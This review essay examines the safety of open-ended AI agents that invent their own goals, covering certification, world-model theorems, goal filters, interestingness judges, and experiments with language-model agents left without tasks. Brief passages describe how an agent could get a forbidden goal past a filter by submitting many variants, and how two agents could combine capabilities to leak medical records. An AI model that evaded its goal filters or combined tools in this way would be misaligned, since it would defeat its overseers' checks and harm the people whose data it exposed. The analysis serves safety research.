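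Novelty doesn't imply thorough exploration either. Hughes and colleagues mention strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can surprise experts for years and still have an obvious weakness that it never encountered.

Taken literally, the definition requires endless novelty and requires every extra observation to help, so no system that eventually stops can meet it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon, about a month for AdA, and suggest a looser version of learnability in which extra observations rarely hurt. In 2024 they judged that models trained on a fixed dataset were not open-ended for anyone able to model that dataset, but accepted that retraining or a changing context could alter this.

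### Whether safety certificates expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and argue that a single inspection cannot settle whether an open-ended system is safe. They write R_t(A) for the harm that an observer expects from an artifact A, given what the observer knows at time t. The artifact is acceptable if R_t(A) ≤ ε, where ε is a chosen limit. Certification fails if one artifact meets this limit but a later one exceeds it.

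Sheth and colleagues define failure here but do not prove that such failures will happen, and novelty and learnability don't imply them. A program that composed ever stranger melodies could satisfy both conditions forever without harming anyone, so R_t would be zero for every artifact. Sheth and colleagues also define an alignment loss, which is lower the better an artifact fits human values, and give it the same kind of threshold. They acknowledge that failure to stay below this threshold can't be derived from novelty and learnability, because it requires a separate notion of human values. The same concession should apply to harm, which also requires a notion that novelty and learnability don't supply.

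Oddly, both estimates in the formula belong to the same observer at the same moment, so an inspector who did the calculation would already know that A* was over the limit and would not certify it. It is more worrying if an inspector passes an artifact that they would reject after learning more, that is, if R_t(A*) ≤ ε but R_t′(A*) > ε for some later time t′.

An inspector can end up in this position without making a mistake. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of an accident and the current estimate is 0.5%. A second inspection will show that the risk is either 0.1%, with probability 0.9, or 4.1%, with probability 0.1. The weighted average is still 0.5%, so the inspector was right to issue the certificate. But the second inspection is worth having because in one case in ten it would lead to the certificate's withdrawal.

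Sheth and colleagues do try to derive one consequence of novelty, which is that the observer will, on average, assign lower and lower probabilities to what the system produces. They assume that a lower loss goes with a higher predicted probability, as it does for cross-entropy, or log loss, where an observer who gave probability p to what actually happened has a loss of −ln p. This is correct for a single prediction. However, the novelty condition compares averages, and averaging can reverse the order:

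| Probability given to what happens | Expected log loss | Mean probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 with chance 0.8, and 0.001 with chance 0.2 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

If the first row describes an earlier artifact and the second a later one, the expected loss has risen, as novelty requires, but so has the mean probability, so the conclusion doesn't follow. It does hold for the geometric mean, which equals e raised to the power of minus the expected loss and so must fall whenever the expected loss rises. This corrected version is arguably more useful for safety. A system that behaves as expected four times in five and very unexpectedly the fifth time looks quite predictable by its mean probability, but the surprises sharply lower its geometric mean.

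Only the part of the argument about evidence holds up. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can put the tidying robot's failure rate below about 1%, but only for the kinds of attempt they sampled. If a share q of its later attempts are of a new kind that the trials didn't cover, the upper bound on its overall failure rate becomes 0.01 × (1 − q) + q, which is about 6% when q is 5% and about 21% when q is 20%. The bound rises because the engineers know less about the robot, which may be no more dangerous than before.

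Novelty alone does not determine how quickly evidence becomes outdated. The loss ℓ(t, T) = 1 + 1/t − 1/T satisfies both conditions, yet for an observer who stops learning at t = 100, it never rises by as much as 0.01. A certificate for such a system might remain good enough indefinitely.

The definition also does not settle whether repeated inspection is enough. Suppose inspectors can tolerate a loss of 100. If ℓ(t, T) = T − t, they can return after every hundred artifacts for as long as the system runs. The loss T² − t² also satisfies both conditions, but it requires inspections to become more frequent. After seeing 10 artifacts, inspectors can let four more go by before the loss passes 100, but after seeing 50, they face a loss of 101 on the next one. At that point, forecasting from past artifacts no longer works, however often people inspect, and they have to examine each new artifact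 before it takes effect.

Sheth and colleagues trace much of the problem to the absence of a fixed objective. They argue that open-ended systems lack the reward function that gives people some basis for predicting what an ordinary reinforcement learner will do. But AlphaGo has a fixed objective and is open-ended by the definition they adopt. Its moves surprised experts, although anyone could have predicted that it would try to win.

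With a bounded goal space, people can similarly know which goals the agent may set and still be surprised by its behaviour. Tests of that behaviour go out of date as the agent learns, but approval of the list of goals lasts until someone changes the list. If the agent invents its goals, those goals are among its artifacts, so approval of them can go out of date too. The case for repeated certification, one of several safeguards that Sheth and colleagues propose, is considerably stronger for such an agent.

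Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, but argue that agents with persistent memory or the ability to modify themselves already show similar, weaker dynamics. That is plausible, though how quickly evidence about such an agent becomes outdated should be measured for each system.

### What agents must know to reach deep goals

Designers could limit how complicated an agent's goals are instead of listing them, in the hope that an agent with simple goals would need to know less about the world and so could do less. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that partly supports this idea but is easy to overinterpret.

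In the theorem, a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that must be completed in order. "Cup on shelf, then book in basket" has depth 2. If a goal can be met in alternative ways, its depth is that of the deepest alternative. Richens and colleagues consider an agent with a maximum failure rate of δ, meaning that for any goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 54% of the time.

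A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover an estimate P̂ of each of these probabilities, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For an agent that fails far more often (δ = 0.9), the bound is still 0.07 at depth 1,001. So an agent that can reach very deep goals, even unreliably, must have learned a lot about how its environment works.

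The proof extracts this knowledge by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that when the tidying robot grabs at a sock, it succeeds with probability 0.7. Someone gives it the goal of making ten grabs, putting the sock back each time, and succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first movement. At k = 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. At k = 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent therefore switches at 7, and 7 out of 10 recovers the probability of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which would still put the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

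A goal with ten grabs has depth 21, because each grab adds two steps (getting into position and seeing the required result) and the opening movement adds one. Deeper goals allow more grabs and so a finer estimate.

The result is different for myopic agents, whose goals all have to come true immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent need not contain a world model, and that its policy places no useful bound on any of the probabilities. Such an agent has to choose the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. It would behave the same way whether its best available grab succeeded 90% of the time or 20% of the time.

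The cap on depth that this seems to recommend would limit the number of sub-goals, not the time a goal takes. "The cup is eventually on the shelf" has a depth of 1 even if getting it there takes a thousand movements. Depth also excludes instrumental sub-goals, such as clearing a space on the shelf, because the agent adds those itself. The theorem about myopic agents covers only goals due at the next step, and the error bound becomes useless at depth 1, so neither result shows what an agent must know if its goals have a depth of 1 but no deadline. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind favours short-sighted training, which limits time rather than depth.

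A more basic difficulty is that although competence at deep goals implies an accurate model, limiting an agent to shallow goals doesn't imply an inaccurate one. The formula gives an upper bound on the model's error but no lower bound. A language model may have learned a great deal about the world from text before anyone gives it a goal, and restricting it to simple goals would not remove that knowledge.

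An agent with few goals may still need an accurate model to do well at them. For each probability, the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like the ones about the sock, and a bounded goal space could be made up of such goals.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe them, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. Breaking a vase violates this last assumption, because no sequence of actions can restore it. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover environments with irreversible accidents, where people would most like to know what an agent understands.

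An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal may be stricter than necessary. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no useful bound on the recovered model's error. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was far simpler than a real one such as a kitchen.

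The theorem could also help people, because it implies that they can find out what a capable agent has learned about its environment by asking it to choose between goals. The tidying robot's six objects can each be in any of five places, so the room has 5⁶ = 15,625 arrangements. With thirty possible moves in each arrangement, there are 468,750 combinations. Asking eleven questions about one outcome of each combination would take about 5.2 million questions, which a computer could get through in an hour and a half at a thousand a second. Richens and colleagues suggest using the model of the environment recovered this way to check an agent's plans for safety. The states of a real home can't be listed so neatly, and they leave finding methods that scale to future work.

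### Tasks that a reward cannot express

The goals in this theorem are logical formulas that can refer to the order of events. Many agents instead learn from a reward, a number they receive after each action. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

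Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a hall and a kitchen, and people want it always to pass them on the same side, whether left or right. In the hall, it earns a for passing on the left and b for passing on the right. In the kitchen, it earns c for the left and d for the right. The two consistent policies earn a + c and b + d per round trip, and the two inconsistent ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make each consistent policy earn more than each inconsistent one.

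The proof assumes that the designers cannot change what counts as a state, but in practice they often can. If the robot remembers which side it used last, the designers can remove the difficulty by rewarding it for using that side again. Without that memory, a test of only the present moment cannot detect the inconsistency, just as a test of the cup's final position cannot detect a vase broken on the way.

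### Combining parts that are safe alone

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) considers what happens when people check the parts of a system separately and then join them. Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set is everything the system can eventually reach by applying the rules. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

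His smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, and only f is forbidden. An agent with just u₁ or just u₂ is safe because it can reach nothing else, but the two agents together can reach f. For instance, one office agent might be able to read customers' medical records but not send anything out, while another can send emails but not read the records. If the two can exchange messages, they can leak the records.

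The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any forbidden capability would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules, and the agent that held that starting capability would have been unsafe by itself. Spera acknowledges that the observation is old and that security researchers have long studied how attackers gain privileges by combining capabilities. His contribution is to state it for AI agents that combine tools.

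Rules with several preconditions seem to be common in practice. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs from two public benchmarks contained at least one. This figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous, since most will be harmless, such as needing both a date and a destination to book a flight.

The counterexample is easy to check by hand, but other parts of the preprint need more caution. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the preprint carries a notice that a provisional patent protects its methods. He claims that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. His own example contradicts this, because starting from nothing, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability separately but add three together.

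The same example disproves a lemma behind Spera's method for listing the capabilities an agent can safely acquire. According to the lemma, any safe new capability must be the only missing precondition of some rule. An agent that starts with no capabilities can safely add u₁, but before the addition the only rule is missing two preconditions. These errors leave the main result intact, but they undermine guarantees that Spera offers users of the method.

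The framework also assumes that capabilities can only add to what a system can do, which implies that any part of a safe system is safe. Real systems often contain a part that stops the others, such as a monitor that blocks outgoing emails containing medical details. Removing the monitor could make the system dangerous, and Spera's rules cannot represent this. Unlike agents in the model, real agents may also fail to use a capability they have, or may share only some of their capabilities.

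Checking a combined system is not hard if people know all the rules. Spera gives an algorithm that computes the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule set, and they can run it on the whole system instead of on its parts. But people rarely know all the rules, and nobody could list them for agents that can write programs and use the web.

The same reasoning applies to goals. The tidying robot might safely put either the vase or the cup on the shelf, but knock the vase off when placing both if the shelf is too narrow. Approving each of the thirty single placements separately therefore doesn't show that all 2,905 goals combining up to three of them are safe. Engineers who know the width of the shelf can exclude the unsafe pairs with one change to the rule that builds the goal space, but open goal invention has no such rule.

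## Experiments that restrict or filter an agent's self-set goals

Engineers who let an agent invent its own goals no longer have a rule that defines the possible goals. They can still steer how the agent generates goals, so that it produces more of the kind people want, or they can judge each goal after the agent proposes it and reject the bad ones. Researchers have tried both, but mainly to make agents more useful or inventive, so the results bear on safety only indirectly.

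### From a person's purpose to a robot's goals

Baldassarre and colleagues devised their purpose framework for robots that explore places such as homes, where there is almost no limit to what they could learn. A robot guided only by curiosity might spend its time on things nobody needs it to learn, such as the noises that saucepan lids make. The framework connects what the robot practises to what somebody wants from it.

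It starts with a human purpose, such as sorting fruit, which takes a different concrete form in each kitchen. In one kitchen it might mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

The robot also has purposes, which the 2024 version of the framework called "desires", a word that a 2025 revision mostly drops. Designers hardwire some purposes, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns the others, called missions, from a user's instructions or demonstrations. In any kitchen, it then works out which states of the room would fulfil its purposes, and those states become its goals. If a robot with the fruit-sorting mission comes across mangoes for the first time, it can set itself the goal of putting them in the blue bowl.

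Baldassarre and colleagues count the robot as aligned with the person when both would accept the same states of the room as fulfilling the purpose. Suppose a kitchen has two red apples, two green pears and two bowls. The fruit can go in the bowls in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the person accepts the two that put the apples in one bowl and the pears in the other. A robot that has learned to sort by colour accepts the same two, so it is perfectly aligned in this kitchen. If a green apple replaces one of the red ones and a red pear replaces one of the green ones, the person still accepts two arrangements, but the robot accepts a different two.

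Baldassarre and colleagues see difficulties with all three ways of giving a robot a purpose. Designers can hardwire the purpose, but they have to state it correctly. If they write "don't damage the fruit" as a limit on grip force, the robot can still damage a peach by dropping it. The user can state the purpose in words, but the user and the robot may understand "sorted" differently. The robot can also infer the purpose from examples the user approves, but this takes the user's time and, as with the apples and pears, may leave more than one interpretation open.

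A robot with the right mission can still set itself the wrong goals. If its mission is to put fruit in containers, for example, it has to recognise which objects in the kitchen are fruit and which are containers, and it might choose somebody's handbag for the plums.

The robot also has to be able to reach the goals it finds, and how much ability it needs depends on what the person wants. If the person only wants the fruit sorted tonight, the robot needs to find one acceptable arrangement and reach it reliably, but a robot meant to be ready for any sorting job needs to be able to reach every acceptable arrangement. For the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues measure the robot's average competence over all the acceptable arrangements. If there are 200 and the robot reaches 50 of them nine times in ten and the rest never, its average is 0.225, although it could still do tonight's job well.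 Raising that average takes a lot more practice, and the robot can break things while it practises.

The framework doesn't give the robot a bounded goal space. The 2025 revision even lets the robot create its own missions to support existing ones, and new ways to represent what it is trying to achieve. It suggests language as a promising medium for this. A human purpose still guides the search, but a robot that can describe its missions in language could describe almost any mission.

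### A robot told which objects matter

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested one version of this idea on a simulated robot arm with a gripper. The arm was fixed in the middle of a table, filmed by a camera, and surrounded by two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user stated a purpose aloud, either "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green. Software transcribed the speech, an object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model selected the objects relevant to the purpose. The red cube was never relevant and was included only as a distraction.

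The robot learned with a modified version of LEXA, an existing method with two parts. The exploring part uses several predictors to forecast the result of each action, and it earns a reward where their forecasts differ, since a difference suggests that the robot has something to learn. The other part takes a stored camera image as its goal and practises making the scene match it. The robot's self-set goals are therefore pictures of things it has already seen, so they depend heavily on where it has explored. For example, if it has never lifted a cube, it has no picture of a lifted cube to use as a goal.

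Cartoni and colleagues changed how the agent explored. They started the arm near a relevant object. They also added a reward of 1 whenever the gripper was within 15 cm of that object, and another reward of 1 whenever the object was at least 5 cm above its starting height. They kept the original novelty reward and weighted the three rewards equally.

They compared this robot with plain LEXA and with ALAN*, their reconstruction of a later method whose code was unavailable. ALAN* also starts the gripper near objects and rewards the robot for changing its surroundings, but it does not account for which objects a user cares about. They then tested all the robots on 24 goals, each given as an image. Six goals were arm postures, two were reaching a cube, eight were pushing a cube and eight were putting a cube in the correct box. The cube goals were split evenly between blue and green, so nine fitted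 each purpose and nine involved the other cube.

The robots with a purpose did better than both alternatives on goals that involved the relevant cube. They learned to pick it up and put it in a box, which the other two methods had not begun to learn. They also pushed it more successfully, although no reward favoured pushing. They lost some performance on goals that involved the other cube. All the methods did about equally well on postures, with ALAN* slightly behind.

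The experiment was small, with nine training runs for LEXA and three for every other condition. If two methods with three runs each were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that every run of the first beat every run of the second. Against the nine LEXA runs, that chance falls to 1 in 220. The result for picking up cubes is the most convincing because the comparison methods made no progress on it, though a reward for lifting a cube makes it much easier to learn to pick one up. The language model's task was also easy, since choosing the blue object from a list of coloured cubes is much simpler than deciding which things in a kitchen matter for "getting ready for the baby".

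Cartoni and colleagues measured how well the robot learned skills relevant to its user. They didn't measure whether the method prevented harm, and the table held nothing the robot could harm. Their method makes some goals more attractive but doesn't forbid any, so the robot could still pick a stored picture of the red cube as its goal. The reward could even favour an accident. Suppose novelty is scored from 0 to 1, like the other two rewards, and the total is the average of the three. Lifting the blue cube in a familiar way earns (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the robot has never seen a vase get knocked over, lifting the cube in a way that knocks one over earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.

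A robot that is clumsy with the green cube hasn't learned to leave it alone, so weaker performance on irrelevant goals isn't in itself a safety benefit. If anything, people would prefer a robot that handles irrelevant objects well and has a good reason not to touch them.

Cartoni and colleagues plan to test the method on physical robots and in more complicated scenes. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project behind this work aims to reach the fifth of nine technology readiness levels, at which developers validate a technology in a realistic setting. In such trials, researchers could count broken objects and entries into forbidden rooms as well as skills learned, which would provide the evidence about harm that the simulation lacks.

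### Choosing goals by how interesting they are

A filter selects from the supply of goals without restricting that supply. *OMNI* (2023) proposes a filter for agents in environments with unlimited possible tasks. Choosing tasks by learning progress ignores whether they are worth learning, which matters more as trivial tasks multiply. Suppose the tidying robot is improving equally fast at 1,000 goals, of which 990 involve putting the cup a millimetre further along the shelf and ten involve new skills. If it chooses by learning progress, it will spend 1% of its practice on the new skills.

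*OMNI* adds a foundation model, a large model trained on a great deal of human-made data, to judge which tasks are interesting. The reasoning is that people find it very hard to define "interesting" or "worthwhile" but constantly write about what interests them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned some of what they find interesting. If such a judge approved 5% of the millimetre goals and nine of the ten new ones, the share of the robot's practice spent on new skills would rise from 1% to about 15%.

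Agents that used the judge outperformed both agents that chose tasks at random and agents that relied on learning progress alone. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that the judgement of interest contributed to the improvement. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments that a model writes in code, so the tasks no longer have to come from one ready-made world. This brings the system closer to open goal invention and gives the judge a larger role.

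But a judge that selects goals for how interesting they are can increase the share that are harmful. Suppose 1% of the goals an agent proposes are harmful. If the judge rates harmful and harmless goals as equally interesting, 1% of the goals it passes will also be harmful, so the filter won't improve safety. But a harmful goal, such as taking a lock apart, may be more interesting than a harmless one, such as moving a cup. If the judge passes 60% of the harmful goals and 20% of the harmless ones, about 3% of the goals it passes will be harmful.

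A system that already consults a model about every goal could easily also ask it whether the goal is acceptable. *OMNI*'s comparisons don't show how well a model would judge this, but they suggest that a model's judgement can usefully shape what an agent learns, which any such filter would need.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) objects that earlier agents took their notion of interest from a model without comparing it with what people select. The paper makes this comparison for mathematics, testing a language model and a set of computable features of theorems against mathematicians' choices. The model and the features complemented each other, so designers may do better to combine a model with a different kind of measure than to rely on the model alone.

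Two judges can also agree about what is interesting for different reasons. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) examines whether people and language models give mathematics problems similar interest ratings, and whether they find the same things interesting about a problem. The reasons matter for a filter because agreement on familiar goals may not carry over to new ones. For example, one judge might like a problem for its short, elegant statement and another for its surprising proof, so they may disagree about a new problem that has only one of these qualities.

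### Rules, penalties and budgets

Designers can also write rules about which goals an agent may adopt. In the purpose framework, these rules could be purposes with negative value, which mark outcomes the robot should avoid. Baldassarre and colleagues give "do not break things" and "do not interrupt humans while they are talking together" as examples. Whether such a rule forbids anything depends on how the robot chooses between conflicting purposes.

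They illustrate the choice with a made-up scenario. A user wants a robot to visit people during the day, but the robot also needs to charge its battery. The user gives visits a priority of 10, and the designers have given charging a priority of 2. The robot multiplies the value of each option by its priority, so if a visit is worth 1, it will charge only when charging is worth more than 5. It spends its days visiting and risks a flat battery, and at night it passes close to a sleeping person. The user then cuts the priority of visits to 5 and gives approaching people at night a negative value. In the scenario, the robot then charges in time and doesn't disturb the sleeping person.

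The revised settings would not always protect the sleeper. Suppose approaching them at night is worth −1, which becomes −5 after multiplying by the priority, and the only charger is beside the bed. Once charging is worth more than 2.5, it outweighs the penalty, and the robot goes in. Under this arrangement, the robot will break a rule whenever something else is worth enough. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict ranking in which the robot must satisfy high-priority purposes such as safety before it considers the others. Then no battery level would justify waking the sleeper, but the robot might run out of charge in the hall. For rules against serious harm, the strict ranking seems clearly better, provided that the rules at the top are few and don't contradict one another.

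The scenario also shows a person correcting a purpose after watching the robot misbehave. That is a sensible way to deal with lost sleep, but not with accidents that nobody can undo. The correcting also never really finishes because, as Sheth and colleagues argue, guidance that once suited an open-ended system can become ineffective as the agent and its surroundings change. For example, a rule that keeps the robot out of the back bedroom protects the baby only until the family moves the cot. Sheth and colleagues also argue that safety certificates for such systems expire.

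Designers of agents built on language models usually put rules in the prompt, but Menon and colleagues found that agents do not consistently follow even a goal assigned there. A rule about self-set goals is harder to follow, because the agent has to notice that the rule applies to a goal it has just thought of.

A complexity budget would cap how complex a self-set goal may be, regardless of its subject. Capping the tidying robot at three placements per goal instead of six removes about 94% of its goals without anyone having to decide which are bad. A cap works much less well when goals are sentences, because "Delete everything" is only two words long, while a harmless recipe may be two hundred. Limiting the number of steps has the problem noted earlier with Richens and colleagues' theorem, that a one-step goal can still take a thousand movements to reach.

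A budget probably does more to help the people or models who judge an agent's goals than to prevent harm directly. A judge is more likely to understand "put the cup and the book on the shelf" than a plan with forty conditions. If designers combine a budget with a filter, the budget rules out the goals that the filter is most likely to misjudge. A budget alone would let through every simple harmful goal.

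### Finding wanted skills without unwanted ones

A safety filter has to be judged partly by whether it blocks every unwanted outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this called selective discovery. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best solution it has found for each. The algorithm creates new candidates by varying stored ones, so an experimenter can steer the search by choosing which niches' solutions to vary. The experimenter gives the algorithm lists of wanted and unwanted niches. To succeed, it has to find high-scoring solutions for all the wanted niches without ever finding one for an unwanted niche.

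For a household robot, opening jars might be a wanted niche and opening locked doors an unwanted one. Both skills use a firm grip and a twist, so a search that finds how to open jars may be only a few variations away from turning door handles. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might use the niches' meanings to avoid the unwanted ones. But if it avoided everything related to gripping and turning, it would probably never open a jar.

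The test is very demanding because it requires that a search never land in an unwanted niche. Suppose a search tries 100,000 candidates, and the experimenter wants a 95% chance that none of them is unwanted. If every candidate carries the same independent risk p, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ has to be at least 0.95, so p can be at most about one in two million. If one candidate in 1,000 would be unwanted without a filter, the filter can miss no more than about one unwanted candidate in 2,000. A filter that caught 99% of them would still let through about one per 100,000 candidates tried, which is enough to fail the test.

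They also suggest a simpler version, in which a search has to find as many new robot behaviours as it can without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. The usual way to find out whether a behaviour causes a crash is to run it, so the algorithm needs another way to predict crashes.

Both versions assume that someone can say in advance what is unwanted. A good result would show that an open-ended search can avoid known dangers, which would be valuable, but not that it avoids dangers nobody thought to list.

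Ecoffet and colleagues also propose testing whether such a search can be steered when the aim is perfectly clear. They would train a controller to set the search's incentives, giving it an exact statement of the ideal objective. If the search still departed from that objective, better statements of human values would not be enough to fix the problem.

### When the judge does not understand the goal

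People can also filter goals themselves. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that human selection might make open-ended search safer, and they cite experiments in which it made a search for novelty more efficient. But at ten seconds a goal, a person would need about 278 hours to judge 100,000 goals. Judging 2,000 would take under six hours, and they suggest training a model on human preferences to guide the rest of the search. The model would then have to score goals unlike any that its trainers saw, including some that the trainers may not have been able to judge either.

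*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that a model of human taste becomes unreliable in fields that human intuition has not yet explored, where it is unclear how well a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end. People and AI systems also learn differently and start from different knowledge, so what helps a person learn need not help a machine. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it concerns progress. The same reasoning applies to danger, because a model that learned from human writing has the least information about subjects people have not written about.

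The two studies of mathematics compare models with people's choices or ratings, so they can reveal disagreements only about problems people understand. To test a judge on work beyond its own ability, an experimenter needs another source of correct answers. For instance, the experimenter can give a weak judge problems that a stronger one can check. This method doesn't cover goals that nobody can check.

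A filter can do something sensible with a goal it doesn't understand if it recognises that it doesn't understand it. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals. The judge understands 8,000 of them, of which 80 are harmful, and it catches 76 of those without rejecting anything harmless. It doesn't understand the other 2,000, of which 100 are harmful. The outcome depends almost entirely on what it does with the goals it doesn't understand:

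| Goals the judge doesn't understand | Harmful goals approved | Harmless goals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve them all | 104 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 54 | 950 |
| Reject them all | 4 | 1,900 |

Rejecting them all is by far the safest policy, but it confines the agent to goals that the judge already understands. If the judge never changes, the result is close to a bounded goal space, except that nobody can read its boundary as they could read a list or a rule. The policy also excludes some of the most original goals, which are presumably why the designers wanted an agent that invents goals. A judge that is confidently wrong can't identify which goals belong in the table.

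A filter is also more likely to approve a harmful goal if the agent keeps proposing them. If the filter misses 1% of harmful goals and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 69 variations on a forbidden goal has an even chance of getting at least one approved. The agent can do this without intending to, by learning from the goals that are approved and proposing more like them.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 5% of harmful goals will both miss 0.25% if their mistakes are independent. If they share a blind spot that covers 4% of harmful goals, as two models with similar training might, they will both miss slightly more than 4%. The finding that computable features complemented the language model's judgement of theorems is therefore worth taking seriously, though a measure of danger would be harder to compute.

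The alternative is to let the agent pursue the goal in a setting where a bad outcome does no damage, and judge the result. An engineer who can't tell what a strange goal would lead to can have a simulated robot try it, then look for broken vases. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to arise when behaviour from a simulation is used in the real world. They suggest studying this cheaply with two simulators, a crude one in which the agent trains and a more accurate one that stands in for reality. Such a trial can reveal that a robot breaks vases only if the simulator contains a vase and someone checks it afterwards.

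## Experiments in which language models choose their own goals

A filter on self-set goals matters only if the agent would otherwise choose goals that people want to reject. Researchers can test whether it would by leaving a language model alone with some tools and observing what it does, or by training a model on problems it invents and measuring how it changes.

### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents with no assigned task. Each agent worked in cycles, ending each one by writing a note to itself that the program passed back at the start of the next. It could also save text in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Szeider ran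 each model three times, for ten cycles a run.

He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent started with how ants find their way, proposed a search algorithm that used a "negative pheromone" to mark paths to avoid, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so in its last cycle it traced through the code and found four bugs.

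In four runs, the agent studied its own thinking. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. In the remaining seven runs, the agent theorised about its own nature. A Claude Opus agent came to this subject through the Ship of Theseus, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and a theory of consciousness.

| Model | Projects | Studies of its own thinking | Theories of its own nature | Messages to operator per run |
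|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in every run. If the patterns had been assigned to runs at random, in the overall proportions, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. So the choice of goal seems to depend on the model. The evidence is a little weaker than this calculation implies, because Szeider sorted the runs himself and reports no second rater. He also used settings that leave little randomness in a model's output, which makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 still produced all three patterns with its randomness set to zero.

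The choices were also narrow. These agents could have written about anything, and in 11 of the 18 runs they wrote about themselves.

The prompt probably explains some of this. It calls the agent "autonomous" and "designed for continuous exploration", describes how it exists in cycles, and tells it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explores its own existence is arguably following instructions. The operator may have contributed too. In one Gemini run, the operator explained that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The three models that wrote to the operator most often never built a project. Perhaps the conversations led them to focus on themselves, or perhaps models that tend to write about themselves also tend to ask more questions. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

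No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is mildly reassuring, but zero cases in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The agents also had no way to act on the outside world, so the experiment could not test whether they would misuse such access. The absence of requests for more tools is more informative than the absence of escapes, because the agents could have asked the operator for tools. Newer models have since replaced all six, and if goals vary this much between models, the newer ones may choose differently.

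In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three simulated worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) without a task. They told each agent to explore freely and learn as much useful information as it could in up to 100 steps, so unlike the agents in Szeider's experiment, these agents knew what they were supposed to do with their freedom. They measured the share of preset checkpoints, such as locations and important objects, that an agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% and GPT-4.1 49.3%, while the small open models scored between 12.6% and 30.9%.

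An agent's narrow behaviour may come from lack of ability or from training. When Ye and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B only to complete assigned tasks, its coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Alternating ordinary task training with training that rewarded discovery reversed the tendency. So an agent that keeps to a small part of its world today may range much further after an upgrade, even if nobody changes its permissions.

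### An agent that kept writing calculators

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent on Qwen3-4B that could do more than Szeider's agents. It could write and run code, and read and write files in the folder that contained its own program. In each run, it proposed a task, planned a solution, ran code, looked at the result and repeated these steps until it finished. It could then save notes for later runs. A user could suggest a task, but the agent was free to modify or replace it.

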